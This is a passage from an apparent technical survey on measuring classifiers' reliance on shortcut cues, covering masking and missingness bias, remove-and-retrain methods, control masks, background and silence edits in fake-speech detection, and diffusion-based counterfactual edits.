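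But many of the highest scores have other explanations. On correctly classified images, space bars, ping-pong balls and ice-hockey pucks had the highest M-TSI for every model. These objects can be as small as one token. If influence were spread randomly over the image, a one-token object would contain the most influential token in only one of every 196 pictures, so a small object almost automatically pushes M-TSI above 1. Poorly drawn boxes have a similar effect. For example, the box covers a few plants in one picture of a rapeseed field and the entire field in another.

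Object size also complicates one of the paper's main findings, that misclassified images show more spurious influence. For the label-trained model, M-TSI averages 0.94 on images that at least one model got wrong and 0.64 on images that every model got right. But this gap comes from small and medium objects, and when the box covers more than 80 tokens, the misclassified images score lower. A-TSI, which should be less sensitive to size, is slightly lower on misclassified images for this model, at 0.51 against 0.54. Only DINO scores higher on misclassified images on both measures and at every object size.

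The choice of map makes a considerable difference. Kang and colleagues recomputed both indices from Grad-CAM maps, and the results barely correlated with the originals (coefficients between −0.01 and 0.33). Masking the 20 tokens ranked highest by token removal lowered the label-trained model's confidence by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM's top 20. That test favors token removal, which ranks tokens by how much removing them lowers confidence. Still, two evaluators using different maps could get quite different values of Δ with the same model and masking budget.

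Kang and colleagues also added noise inside or outside the object and checked whether this agreed with token removal on which images had an index above 1. The two methods agreed on 60 to 80 percent of images, depending on the model and index, but much of this agreement could be due to chance if most images fall below 1 on both. They acknowledge that they have not validated the indices against known spurious correlations, and that the box is only a proxy for the core feature. Influence from outside the box may be legitimate context, and a shortcut inside it, such as a watermark printed across the object, counts as core.

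### Cues that have no location

All these maps assign influence to places in the image, but some cues are not in any particular place. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner's characteristic noise is in every part of the image, so a 16-pixel square hides only about half a percent of it, and the score barely changes wherever the square is placed. Masking the top 5 percent of pixels leaves 95 percent of the noise in place, so Δ may be close to zero even for a model that depends entirely on the noise. The low Δ would then look like a clean result, and the procedure would miss a real shortcut.

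With a blur over the whole picture, there would be no ideal map to compare with. Adebayo and colleagues tested an easier case by blurring only the background, which gave the maps a correct region to highlight, but the four methods still matched it poorly. The exact figures are less certain than those for the tag, because another table in the paper's appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper's text agrees with the low values.

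Texture poses a different problem because it lies on the object. Suppose a classifier recognizes cats by their fur and ignores their shape. Its map highlights the cat and the influential tokens fall inside the box, so the model appears to be using the right part of the image. The map shows which pixels the model uses, but not which property of them. Finding that out requires changing the property while keeping the region in place, as Burgert and colleagues did when they smoothed away texture across entire photographs.

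Comparing whole rankings, as OSCAR does, can detect a cue that is spread out but uneven. In the chest X-rays, the regions that tied the tested model to the sex classifier were widely scattered, and Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may partly explain this. But knowing the regions was of little practical use. Reweighting them raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9 to 30.3 percent for one network and lowered it from 34.6 to 33.4 percent for the other. Fluid around the lungs also appears in different places in different patients, which could explain the weak result equally well.

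A diffuse map is difficult to interpret. *Validating Deep Models for Alzheimer's 18F-FDG PET Diagnosis Across Populations* (2025) used occlusion on a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. On scans from ADNI, a large research collection, the influential regions were strong and concentrated. On scans from a Latin American cohort, where the model performed worse, they were more diffuse and in different places. The paper suggests a mismatch in anatomy or image intensity between the cohorts. A difference in intensity could produce a diffuse map because it would affect the whole scan, but a model that was merely less sure of its answers might produce one too. The cohorts also differed in the number of diagnostic classes, with three in one and two in the other.

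## What a mask does besides removing the cue

A mask also adds something to the image. If the model reacts to that addition, accuracy falls even when the covered pixels were irrelevant, and Δ overstates the model's reliance on them.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this distortion *missingness bias* and studied it on ImageNet photographs. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When half of each picture was black, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network was apparently classifying the mask, since a photograph full of black squares looks a bit like a crossword.

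Predictions drifted whichever patches were removed first. Even when the least salient patches went first, many predictions soon changed, and once a quarter of the picture was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph. For example, the model classified a masked image of a flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle.

A mask over the top 2 to 5 percent of pixels hides far less of the picture, so the distortion should be much smaller. But a small distortion is enough to produce a small Δ.

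The drift can also favour one plausible answer. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a model that correctly answered "tumor" for a brain scan. Masking part of the relevant region did not change the answer, but masking irrelevant regions changed it to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

They measure the drift by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on masked inputs. If p(c) is the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share of masked inputs, then

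missingness bias = Σ q(c) ln(q(c)/p(c)), summed over the classes.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the masked shares from the clean ones measures how much a model's distribution of answers changes under masking, and it is zero when the shares are equal. Suppose a model answers "tumor" for half of the clean scans but only a tenth of the masked ones. The divergence is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37. If the share of "tumor" answers fell only to 45 percent, the divergence would be 0.005.

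The measure can miss changes in individual answers. If masking turned fifty "tumor" answers into "healthy" and fifty "healthy" answers into "tumor", the shares would not change and the divergence would be zero. The measure also counts drift that is the right response to lost evidence, since a scan with its tumour covered does look healthy. Sridhar and colleagues partly address this second problem by not masking the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be, and they report that the skew persisted.

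### How the bias gets into the map

Some attribution methods use masks to build the map, so the bias can affect both the choice of region and the measurement of Δ. LIME, a widely used example, repeatedly masks random sets of regions (1,000 times in Jain and colleagues' experiments) and fits a linear model that predicts the class score from which regions were left unmasked. It uses each region's weight in that model as the region's importance.

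Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the most important patches for each of the 28 pairs. They scored agreement as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 would share about two, for a score of roughly 0.05. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little better than random lists would, so the fill colour largely determined which patches seemed important.

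They then masked the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. For the ResNet, masking the patches ranked highest by its own LIME explanations changed no more predictions than using random explanations or those from another network. Missingness bias can hide a real shortcut in this way, because the model's reaction to black squares outweighs any other effect of the mask, and an evaluator who compares a guided mask with a random one finds no difference.

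### Dropping tokens

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* deletes tokens from a vision transformer to rank them by influence. This removes part of an image without painting over it. It works because each token carries a code for its position, so the remaining tokens keep their places, and the transformer's layers accept any number of tokens.

In Jain and colleagues' experiments, dropping tokens avoided most of the bias. The transformer's predictions stayed spread across the classes even after half the image was removed, and when a prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one. Dropping tokens leaves no fill, so explanations cannot vary with its colour. In the masking test, the transformer's own LIME explanations also changed more predictions than borrowed or random ones did, so the test could now be used to distinguish good explanations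 from bad ones.

Part of the benefit comes from the architecture. A transformer with blacked-out patches already did much better than the ResNet on all three measures, and dropping tokens improved the results further. Both kinds of model were trained with the same basic image augmentations, so more varied training images do not explain the gap.

But masking can cause errors in transformers too. The model that classified a brain with a visible tumour as healthy was a vision transformer given an image with blacked-out patches. Sridhar and colleagues found that hiding patches from the transformer's attention, which has much the same effect as dropping them, sometimes helped little. Their models had a handful of medical classes, while Jain and colleagues' had a thousand everyday ones, and neither paper establishes whether this explains the difference in results. Token dropping is also coarse,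 because the whole token has to be dropped even if the mask covers only part of its patch.

### Correcting the model's outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Their method, MCal, takes the list z of raw class scores and computes

R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is a square table of weights with one row per class and b holds one number per class. If masking always added 2 to the score for "healthy", setting that class's entry in b to −2 would cancel it. With the four classes of the brain-scan task there are only 4² + 4 = 20 numbers to fit.

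They fit W and b on pairs of inputs, one clean and one masked, so that the corrected answer to the masked input matches the model's answer to the clean one. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and each fit took five seconds or less. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is masked, they recommend a separate correction for each masked fraction.

The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. On one of the three image datasets, MCal reduced the divergence from 0.170 to 0.009, while filling the gaps with the average colour reduced it to 0.097 and masking the transformer's attention reduced it to 0.150. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same. Retraining the model on masked inputs sometimes did better than MCal, and on the brain scans it reduced the divergence to 0.0007. Much of MCal's advantage elsewhere seems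 to come from using a separate correction for each share of the input that is masked, since a single correction for all shares usually did worse than retraining.

These results show that a simple shift in the scores explains much of the drift. It is less clear whether the correction makes Δ more accurate, and Sridhar and colleagues did not test it on shortcut cues. MCal is fitted to reproduce the answer the model gave before masking, so fitting it on masks that always cover the suspected cue would train it to undo the loss the evaluator wants to measure. Fitting it on random masks is safer. Even then, the correction depends only on the class scores, so it adjusts a score that fell because of the mask in the same way as one that fell for lack of evidence.

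### Retraining on masked data

Another remedy is to train the network on masked images, so that they are familiar to it at test time. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed an attribution map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measured its accuracy on the altered test set.

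A ResNet-50 that scored 76.68 percent on clean ImageNet photographs fell to 0.5 percent when 90 percent of the pixels were replaced at random. A network trained on such images scored 63.53 percent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore carried most of the information about the class, and most of the first network's 76-point loss occurred because it had not been trained on images like these.

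They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as though those 12 features mattered. With retraining, it did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

However, the retrained network is a different model from the one under test, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If a bird classifier relies only on the water, and the evaluator masks the water in every image and retrains, the new network can learn to recognize the birds and may score as well as the old one. Δ is then close to zero even though the original model relied entirely on the water. A fall in accuracy after retraining shows that the deleted pixels held information that nothing left in the image could replace, but the original model may have used something else.

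The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, 2,700 in all. Jain and colleagues used a variant that trains once, on images with half of the patches missing at random. This largely removed the ResNet's bias, and its own LIME explanations then did better than borrowed or random ones. If a developer trained the deployed model this way from the start, the evaluator could test that model itself, which would avoid the main objection to ROAR.

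### When the shape of the mask gives away the class

A retrained network can also learn to predict the class from the mask itself. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a task where the object is on the left in one class and on the right in the other. A good attribution map highlights the object, so masking the highlighted area removes the object but leaves a hole whose position still identifies the class.

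In one test of how much masks reveal, a network trained only on their outlines, with no image content, reached almost 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on the full images reached 85 percent.

They express the problem in terms of mutual information, I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For the class C, the mask M and the masked image x′,

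I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is everything the masked image reveals about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is what the image adds for someone who already knows the mask, and this is what the test should measure. The second term is what the mask's shape reveals about the class. The third is what the mask would add for someone who already has the masked image. With a flat fill colour, the mask is visible in the masked image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets what the mask's shape reveals.

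Shortcut detection therefore can't combine retraining with the single deletion mask per class that Gu and Shi suggest. If every waterbird image had a hole in the lower half and every landbird image had one in the upper half, a retrained network could score perfectly from the position of the hole alone, and Δ would make it look as if no cue mattered.

ROAD ("remove and debias"), Rong and colleagues' alternative, makes the holes harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves the equations for all of them together, then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognize the averages. (Generating new content for the gap is a more elaborate option with risks of its own.)

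Rong and colleagues judged ROAD by whether different versions of the test ranked eight attribution methods in the same order. With a flat fill, the rankings from removing the most important pixels first and the least important first were uncorrelated (−0.01). With the neighbour-based fill, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also agreed well (0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so they skip the retraining. One evaluation then took 33 seconds, against 3,903 for ROAR. However, agreement between rankings does not establish that Δ is accurate, and filling a hole smoothly from its edges may restore part of a cue that extends beyond the hole.

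### The fill can change the conclusion

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. They deleted patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower area means that confidence fell faster, which is supposed to show that the map found the patches the model uses. The scores for a random order and for the two best attribution methods were:

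| Removal method | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Lowest intensity in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Masking the transformer's attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Gradient Attention Rollout ranks first when the masked patches are filled with black, and Grad-CAM ranks first when they are filled with white or the scan's lowest intensity. The two tie when the transformer's attention skips the patches. This change in ranking is weak evidence, because the confidence intervals overlap in every row of the results table, the test set had only 116 samples, and the model was only 57 percent accurate on a three-class task.

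The best map beats a random order by only 0.009 with black patches, but by 0.176 with attention masking. The black fill lay far outside the normal range of intensities and lowered confidence quickly wherever it was placed, so good and bad maps scored about the same. Poolpol and colleagues make the same claim about fixed fills in general, but in their table a white fill still separates Grad-CAM from random fairly clearly.

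### Random masks of equal area

None of these remedies is perfect, so Gu and Shi recommend comparing the guided mask's effect with that of control masks. Suppose a bird classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 on untouched photographs and 0.72 under a guided mask, a raw drop of 0.18. Under masks of equal area in random places, its accuracy is 0.80, a drop of 0.10. The excess is 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08, so more than half of the raw drop would have occurred wherever the mask was placed.

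The excess also has a margin of error. With 1,000 test images, the difference between 0.80 and 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.02 if the two scores are independent, so an excess of 0.08 is clearly above zero. With 116 images, as in the breast MRI study, the standard error would be nearly 0.06, so the excess could easily be noise.

A random mask tends to cover less of the object than a guided one. If the bird fills a fifth of the picture, a fifth of a random mask will lie on the bird on average, but most of the guided mask might lie on it. The whole excess could then come from hiding the bird. An evaluator with outlines of the birds can draw random masks that cover as much of the bird as the guided mask does. If accuracy under those masks were 0.73, only 0.01 of excess would remain.

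*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) reports a large excess of this kind for a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy was 83.8 percent without a mask, 77.7 percent with random regions masked, and 36.5 percent with the same number of regions chosen by the model's attention. The excess is 41.2 points. However, the task is to find details in a picture, so the regions the model attended to may well contain the core feature.

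The control can also subtract too much. If the cue is a lake that fills most of the picture, random masks will hide much of it too, so subtracting their effect removes part of the reliance the evaluator is trying to detect.

Equal area alone does not make two masks comparable, because the arrangement of the removed pixels also affects accuracy. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from photographs of 200 bird species and retrained. Accuracy was 71 percent when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28 percent when they formed one random rectangle. A compact guided mask will therefore tend to lower accuracy more than scattered control pixels do, even when it is placed arbitrarily. Song and colleagues also found that blurring an attribution map, which cannot add information about the model, improved its score in 76 of 81 comparisons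 under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. The best control is the guided mask itself, moved to a random position.

Ideally, the control should also change the input as much as the tested edit does. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, checked this for six models that detect crimes and accidents in surveillance footage. They represented each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, deleted parts of the graph, and used a generator to rebuild the features that the models take as input. Deleting the chains of events that lead to an outcome lowered the models' scores on an accuracy measure by 4.23 to 6.78 points. Deleting the same number of random nodes changed the scores by between −1.45 and 1.13 points, even though it changed the features of the anomalous videos about as much.

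The random control also exposed a faulty version of D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's method. When they trained the generator to make the targeted deletions stand out, one model dropped 42 points under random deletions and none under targeted ones. The models were reacting to unnatural features. Without the random control, the targeted drops of up to 43 points in other models would have looked convincing.

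Comparisons between models need this control as well. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026), guided masking reduced one architecture's performance more than another's, which is conventionally taken as a sign of more faithful maps. But a model that is less robust to missing features would also show a larger drop, so a fair comparison would use how far each model's drop under guided masking exceeds its drop under the control.

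### Classes that lack the cue

For their next control, Gu and Shi apply the same mask to classes without the cue. If accuracy falls by 0.05 in those classes, from 0.88 to 0.83, and by 0.18 in the suspected class, the difference of 0.13 is specific to the suspected class.

This difference can arise without any shortcut. A mask built for one class may cover the place where its objects usually appear, while the objects of other classes are elsewhere in the frame. Missingness bias can produce the same pattern. For example, a scan classifier that uses no shortcut cue might have an accuracy of 0.90 on both tumours and healthy brains, but drift towards answering "healthy" under any mask. If masking lowers its accuracy on tumours to 0.72 and raises its accuracy on healthy brains to 0.97, the drops are 0.18 and −0.07. Their difference is 0.25, which is larger than in the bird example. Random masks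 on the tumour scans would reveal the problem, because they would also push the answers towards "healthy".

An evaluator who cannot name the cue also doesn't know which classes lack it. If the evaluator compares several kinds of waterbird that share a watery background, masking the background will lower accuracy on all of them about equally, and the difference between classes will be near zero even though the model relies heavily on the background.

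### Different fills

The remaining control repeats the test with different fills. The bird classifier might give these results, with 0.90 as its accuracy on untouched photographs:

| Fill | Guided mask | Random masks | Raw drop | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Average colour | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Blur | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The raw drop is three times as large with a black fill as with a blurred one, so the fill accounts for much of it. The excess varies less between fills, which makes it more likely that the mask's location matters.

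Agreement between fills is reassuring only if they distort the input in different ways. When Jain and colleagues replaced black with the average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel, the ResNet's predictions shifted in much the same way. All four fills leave sharp-edged squares, so a model that reacts to the edges will react to every fill.

Blur reduced the bias in their experiments, but they could still roughly make out the contents of a completely blurred photograph. The low excess in the last row could therefore mean that a black mask exaggerates the model's reliance, or that a blurred lake still looks enough like a lake for the model to use it.

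## Replacing content instead of deleting it

An evaluator can avoid much of the missingness bias by putting in plausible content instead of a mask, such as another background, another colour or a longer silence. Some of these edits also cover a whole class of cues without the evaluator having to name any of them. For example, replacing everything behind a bird changes the water, the reeds and the light.

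### Swapping backgrounds and colours

*Noise or Signal* (2020) tests image classifiers in this way on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad classes. The test images show an object from one photograph on the background of another. In the version called Mixed-Same, the background comes from a photograph of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from a random class. Reliance on the background is then

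BG-gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand.

Across ten classifiers, accuracy was 6.0 to 22.0 points higher on Mixed-Same than on Mixed-Rand. The classifier with the largest gap scored 76.2 percent on Mixed-Same and 54.2 percent on Mixed-Rand.

Pasting leaves cut edges and mismatched lighting, which could lower accuracy on their own. Both versions have these flaws, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely cancels their effect. Mixed-Same is a *placebo edit*, meaning one of the same kind and size as the tested edit that leaves the suspected cue in place.

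The size of Δ also depends on which label the new content favours. Suppose a model classifies Lin and colleagues' red and green digits by colour alone, and colour matches the label in 85 percent of examples. Recolouring every digit at random lowers the model's accuracy from 85 to 50 percent, a Δ of 35 points. Swapping red and green throughout lowers it to 15 percent, a Δ of 70 points, although the model relies on colour equally in both tests.

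A background from another class works partly like that swap because it gives the classifier evidence for a wrong answer, whereas a neutral background only removes evidence for the right one. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on plain black, plain white and 1/f noise, a random pattern in which coarse variations are stronger than fine ones, as in photographs. But a classifier has rarely seen such backgrounds in training, so missingness bias returns.

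Colour edits involve the same trade-off. Turning a photograph grey removes every colour cue but produces an unusual input. Swapping colours between photographs keeps the colours familiar but creates oddities such as blue tomatoes. Both edits damage the core feature if the task depends on colour, such as sorting ripe tomatoes from unripe ones.

A background swap can also show that a model does not depend on the background. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, tested a detector that finds harbour seals in drone photographs. They took 44 photographs in which it had found seals and pasted the seals from each into 15 generated scenes, including deserts, offices and cities. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of the 660 pictures (6.4 percent), so it evidently does not need ice or water around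 a seal to detect it.

Beach, rocky and winter scenes account for 29 of the 42 failures. The true number of failures may be higher. The detector also labelled some clouds and studio equipment as seals, so if any detection in a picture counted as a success, some pictures would have passed even though the detector missed the real seal.

### Silence and filters in fake-speech detection

An evaluator can sometimes change a suspected cue in a sound recording without changing the core feature. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, studied detectors that decide whether a voice is human or synthetic. They distinguish synthesis traces from dataset artefacts. Synthesis traces, such as phase irregularities, come from generating speech and are the core feature. Dataset artefacts, such as the length of silence before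 the first word, come from incidental choices in one production pipeline. These artefacts predict the label only because the training data come from a few pipelines.

Rubio and colleagues altered three properties of the test recordings:

- Non-speech: they added 4 seconds of silence or white noise before or after the recording.
- Spectrum: they cut out the band from 0 to 2, 2 to 5 or 5 to 8 kHz, or downsampled the recording to 8 kHz.
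- Energy: they added white noise to the whole recording at three strengths, or changed its peak level.

Each edit was applied to the synthetic recordings alone and then to all recordings. Adding silence is the cleaner test because it leaves the speech and any synthesis traces in it unchanged. Cutting out a frequency band can remove both a shortcut cue and synthesis traces, so a drop in accuracy does not show which the detector was using.

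The detectors combined XLS-R, a large pretrained speech model, with a smaller classifier. Rubio and colleagues trained them on ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection, or on both that and the newer ASVspoof 5. They varied the training recordings either with RawBoost, which adds noise and distortion, or with a broader mix of changes that included trimming silences. Their measure was a detection cost, a weighted sum of accepted fakes and rejected human voices, from which they computed

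relative degradation = (cost after the edit − clean cost) / clean cost.

The table shows the results on ASVspoof 2019 when only the synthetic recordings began with added silence. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

| Training | Clean cost | Relative degradation | Increase in cost | Cost after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, RawBoost, XLS-R frozen | 0.109 | +1.43 | +0.16 | 0.26 |
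| 2019 data, RawBoost | 0.004 | +63.73 | +0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2019 data, broader mix | 0.203 | +0.49 | +0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both collections, RawBoost | 0.006 | +15.60 | +0.09 | 0.10 |
| Both collections, broader mix | 0.261 | −0.22 | −0.06 | 0.20 |

The relative degradation of 63.73 is so large because the clean cost was only 0.004. The detector with a frozen XLS-R ended at the same cost, 0.26, but its relative degradation was only 1.43 because it started at 0.109. Any clean cost between 0.0035 and 0.0045 would be rounded to 0.004, so the increase in cost could be as low as 0.22 or as high as 0.29.

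Comparisons between test sets have the same problem. In ASVspoof 2021, the human recordings had already lost their leading silence. The second detector in the table had a relative degradation from leading noise of 0.67 on this set, down from 65.95 on the 2019 recordings, and Rubio and colleagues link this drop to the weaker cue. But the clean cost was higher on the 2021 recordings, at 0.302, so the absolute increase in cost fell only from about 0.26 to 0.20.

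Relative figures can be compared within one model because its clean cost stays the same. For the detector with a clean cost of 0.004, leading silence did more harm than any filter or any noise laid over the speech. The degradation was almost the same when all recordings began with silence (63.07), so nearly all the new errors were synthetic voices that the detector accepted as human. This is good evidence that it relied on silence.

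Rubio and colleagues also state that the detectors trained with silence trimming no longer depend on the cue at all, but their results do not support that. One of these detectors still lost 0.10 when the synthetic recordings began with silence. The other lost about 0.26 when all recordings began with silence, and about 0.64 when they began with noise.

The order of padding and cutting could have spoiled the silence test. The detectors take in 64,600 samples, about 4.04 seconds, and 4 seconds of padding take up 64,000 of them. If the recordings were padded before they were cut to this length, leading silence would have left only 600 samples of speech. The results suggest that this did not happen, because one detector's detection cost fell by 11 percent when all recordings began with silence, which would be hard to explain if almost no speech was left.

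The filter results are harder to interpret. Removing the lowest band from all recordings made every detector perform worse, and Rubio and colleagues conclude that the filter hid genuine synthesis traces. Hiding those traces should let synthetic voices pass as human. But three of the five detectors performed better when only the synthetic recordings were filtered, so their decline came from rejecting filtered human voices. Missingness bias would explain this at least as well, since a voice without its low frequencies sounds unnatural.

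### Generating the edit with FastDiME

Removing a pacemaker from a chest X-ray means filling in the tissue behind it, which requires a generative model. The aim is a *counterfactual edit*, a changed copy of an input that differs from the original in one feature only. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, introduced a method called FastDiME for this purpose. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. To remove a pacemaker, it proceeds as follows:

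1. It adds noise to the X-ray up to an intermediate level.
2. It estimates the clean image. If x is the noisy image, ε the network's estimate of the noise and a the share of the original signal's variance that remains at this step, the estimate is (x − √(1 − a) ε) / √a.
3. A separate classifier, trained to recognize pacemakers, scores this estimate. The method computes how the pixels would have to change to make "no pacemaker" more likely, with a penalty for departing from the original.
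4. It removes a little noise and shifts the image in the direction found in step 3.
5. In the second half of the process, it marks the pixels where the estimate clearly differs from the original and resets all the others to the original.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left.

An older method, DiME, ran a complete generation at every step to obtain a clean image. Estimating that image directly, as in step 2, helped cut the time for 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

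The evaluator then compares the tested model's confidence on the original image and on the edited one. The evaluator still has to suspect a particular feature, because someone must label images with and without pacemakers to train the classifier in step 3. Instead, the tested model could guide the generator towards any edit that changes its prediction from "disease" to "no disease". Nobody would have to name a cue, but the edit might change both the heart and the pacemaker, and a person would have to work out which change mattered.

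To check the method, Weng and colleagues trained models on data in which 100, 75 or 50 percent of the positive images contained the cue, with 50 percent as the balanced case. They then used FastDiME to add or remove the cue in test images. The table gives the average absolute change in confidence:

| Task | Suspected cue | 100% | 75% | 50% (balanced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
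| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the planted association, as it should. But it was still 0.03 to 0.14 for the models trained on balanced data, where using the cue would have helped little. An evaluator who measured a change of 0.12 on a model with an unknown training history could not tell whether the model used the cue.

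Absolute values are part of the problem because they add up changes in both directions. The signed average works better for pacemakers. Removing them lowered confidence in an enlarged heart by 0.14 for the 75 percent model and changed it by only 0.01 for the balanced one. For smiles, even the signed average was 0.09 in the balanced model, perhaps because removing a smile also alters wrinkles, which are evidence of age.

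The generator may also have learned correlations of its own. If most patients with pacemakers in its training data have enlarged hearts, it may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by training the classifier in step 3 only on diseased patients and limiting the changed area in step 5. They report that some edits still change more than the cue. In other cases, the classifier's prediction flips early, and the guidance stops before the edit has made a meaningful change.

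### Later generators

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a rapid shift in this field towards diffusion and flow matching, a related technique that turns noise into an image along a learned path. According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), methods that follow a classifier's gradients are slow, while faster ones often make edits that are too weak to see, or alter correlated features together, such as hair colour and gender.

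General-purpose image editors take instructions in words and need no classifier for the cue. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) used one to find which objects matter most when people and vision-language models describe a scene. A language model listed the objects in 307 photographs, a segmentation model outlined them, and the editor Nano Banana 2 removed them one at a time, which gave 1,306 edited pictures. An object's importance was 1 minus the average similarity between descriptions of the scene with and without it. The 19 models in the study depended more on an object's size than people did.

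The procedure resembles occlusion sensitivity but uses objects instead of squares, so nobody has to suspect a particular object. But Wen and colleagues told the language model to leave out background such as sky, sea and ground, and discarded any outline that covered more than 30 percent of the picture. The lake behind a waterbird would therefore have stayed in every edited copy.

### When the edit leaves the cue in place

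A generated edit can leave the cue in place, damage the core feature or add traces of the generator. Alavi measured the first two failures on pictures of birds and cars assembled from known parts. A text-guided editor carried out instructions such as removing a forest background. A vision-language model then served as the *validator*, the person or model that judges whether an edit left the core features intact. It also checked whether the editor had made the requested change.

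Depending on the dataset and the direction of the change, only 14 to 43 percent of the accepted edits flipped the true background, for example from land to water. This understates the editor's ability, since some instructions, such as adding a sailboat, did not require a new background. In a pilot with direct instructions to change the cue, the editor flipped the background in 53 percent of accepted edits on one bird dataset. The validator had classified 92.5 percent of all edits there as having taken effect. None of the three editors in the pilot added or removed a watermark in more than 9 percent of cases.

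Failed edits reduce Δ. If a classifier loses 40 points when the background changes, but only a quarter of the accepted edits change it, Δ is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. A weaker reliance on the background could be lost in noise. Alavi could count the failures because the true background was known and a detector could recognize it, but an evaluator who cannot name the cue has no such detector.

Aghakishiyeva and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to replace seals with boats. The editor produced a plausible boat in only 20 of 44 pictures, and in the other 24 it removed the seal without adding a boat. They report that 26 of the 44 replacements (59.1 percent) ended the detection, but 16 of those 26 were in pictures with no convincing boat.

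The detector still reported a seal in 10 of the 20 pictures with a plausible boat. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues suggest that it confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. But the editor had painted each boat inside an outline drawn around a seal, so part of the seal's shape may have survived.

### When the edit damages the core feature

An edit that changes the bird along with the background can produce a false alarm. One of Alavi's editors, InstructPix2Pix, redraws the whole picture, and it altered the object in 75 to 81 percent of cases. The validator rejected only some of these edits, and the object had changed in 38.5, 63.7 and 81.4 percent of the edits it accepted on the three datasets.

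Suppose a classifier that ignores the background scores 95 percent when the bird is intact and 50 percent when the editor has altered it. If 38.5 percent of the accepted edits altered the bird, accuracy across all accepted edits would be 0.615 × 0.95 + 0.385 × 0.50 = 0.78. Δ would be 17 points, all of it due to the altered birds.

Protecting the object solved most of this problem. When Alavi pasted the original object back or repainted only the area outside its outline, at most one of the more than 2,000 accepted edits per dataset altered the object in the main test. Both methods require an outline of the core feature, and they also leave unchanged any shortcut cue on the object.

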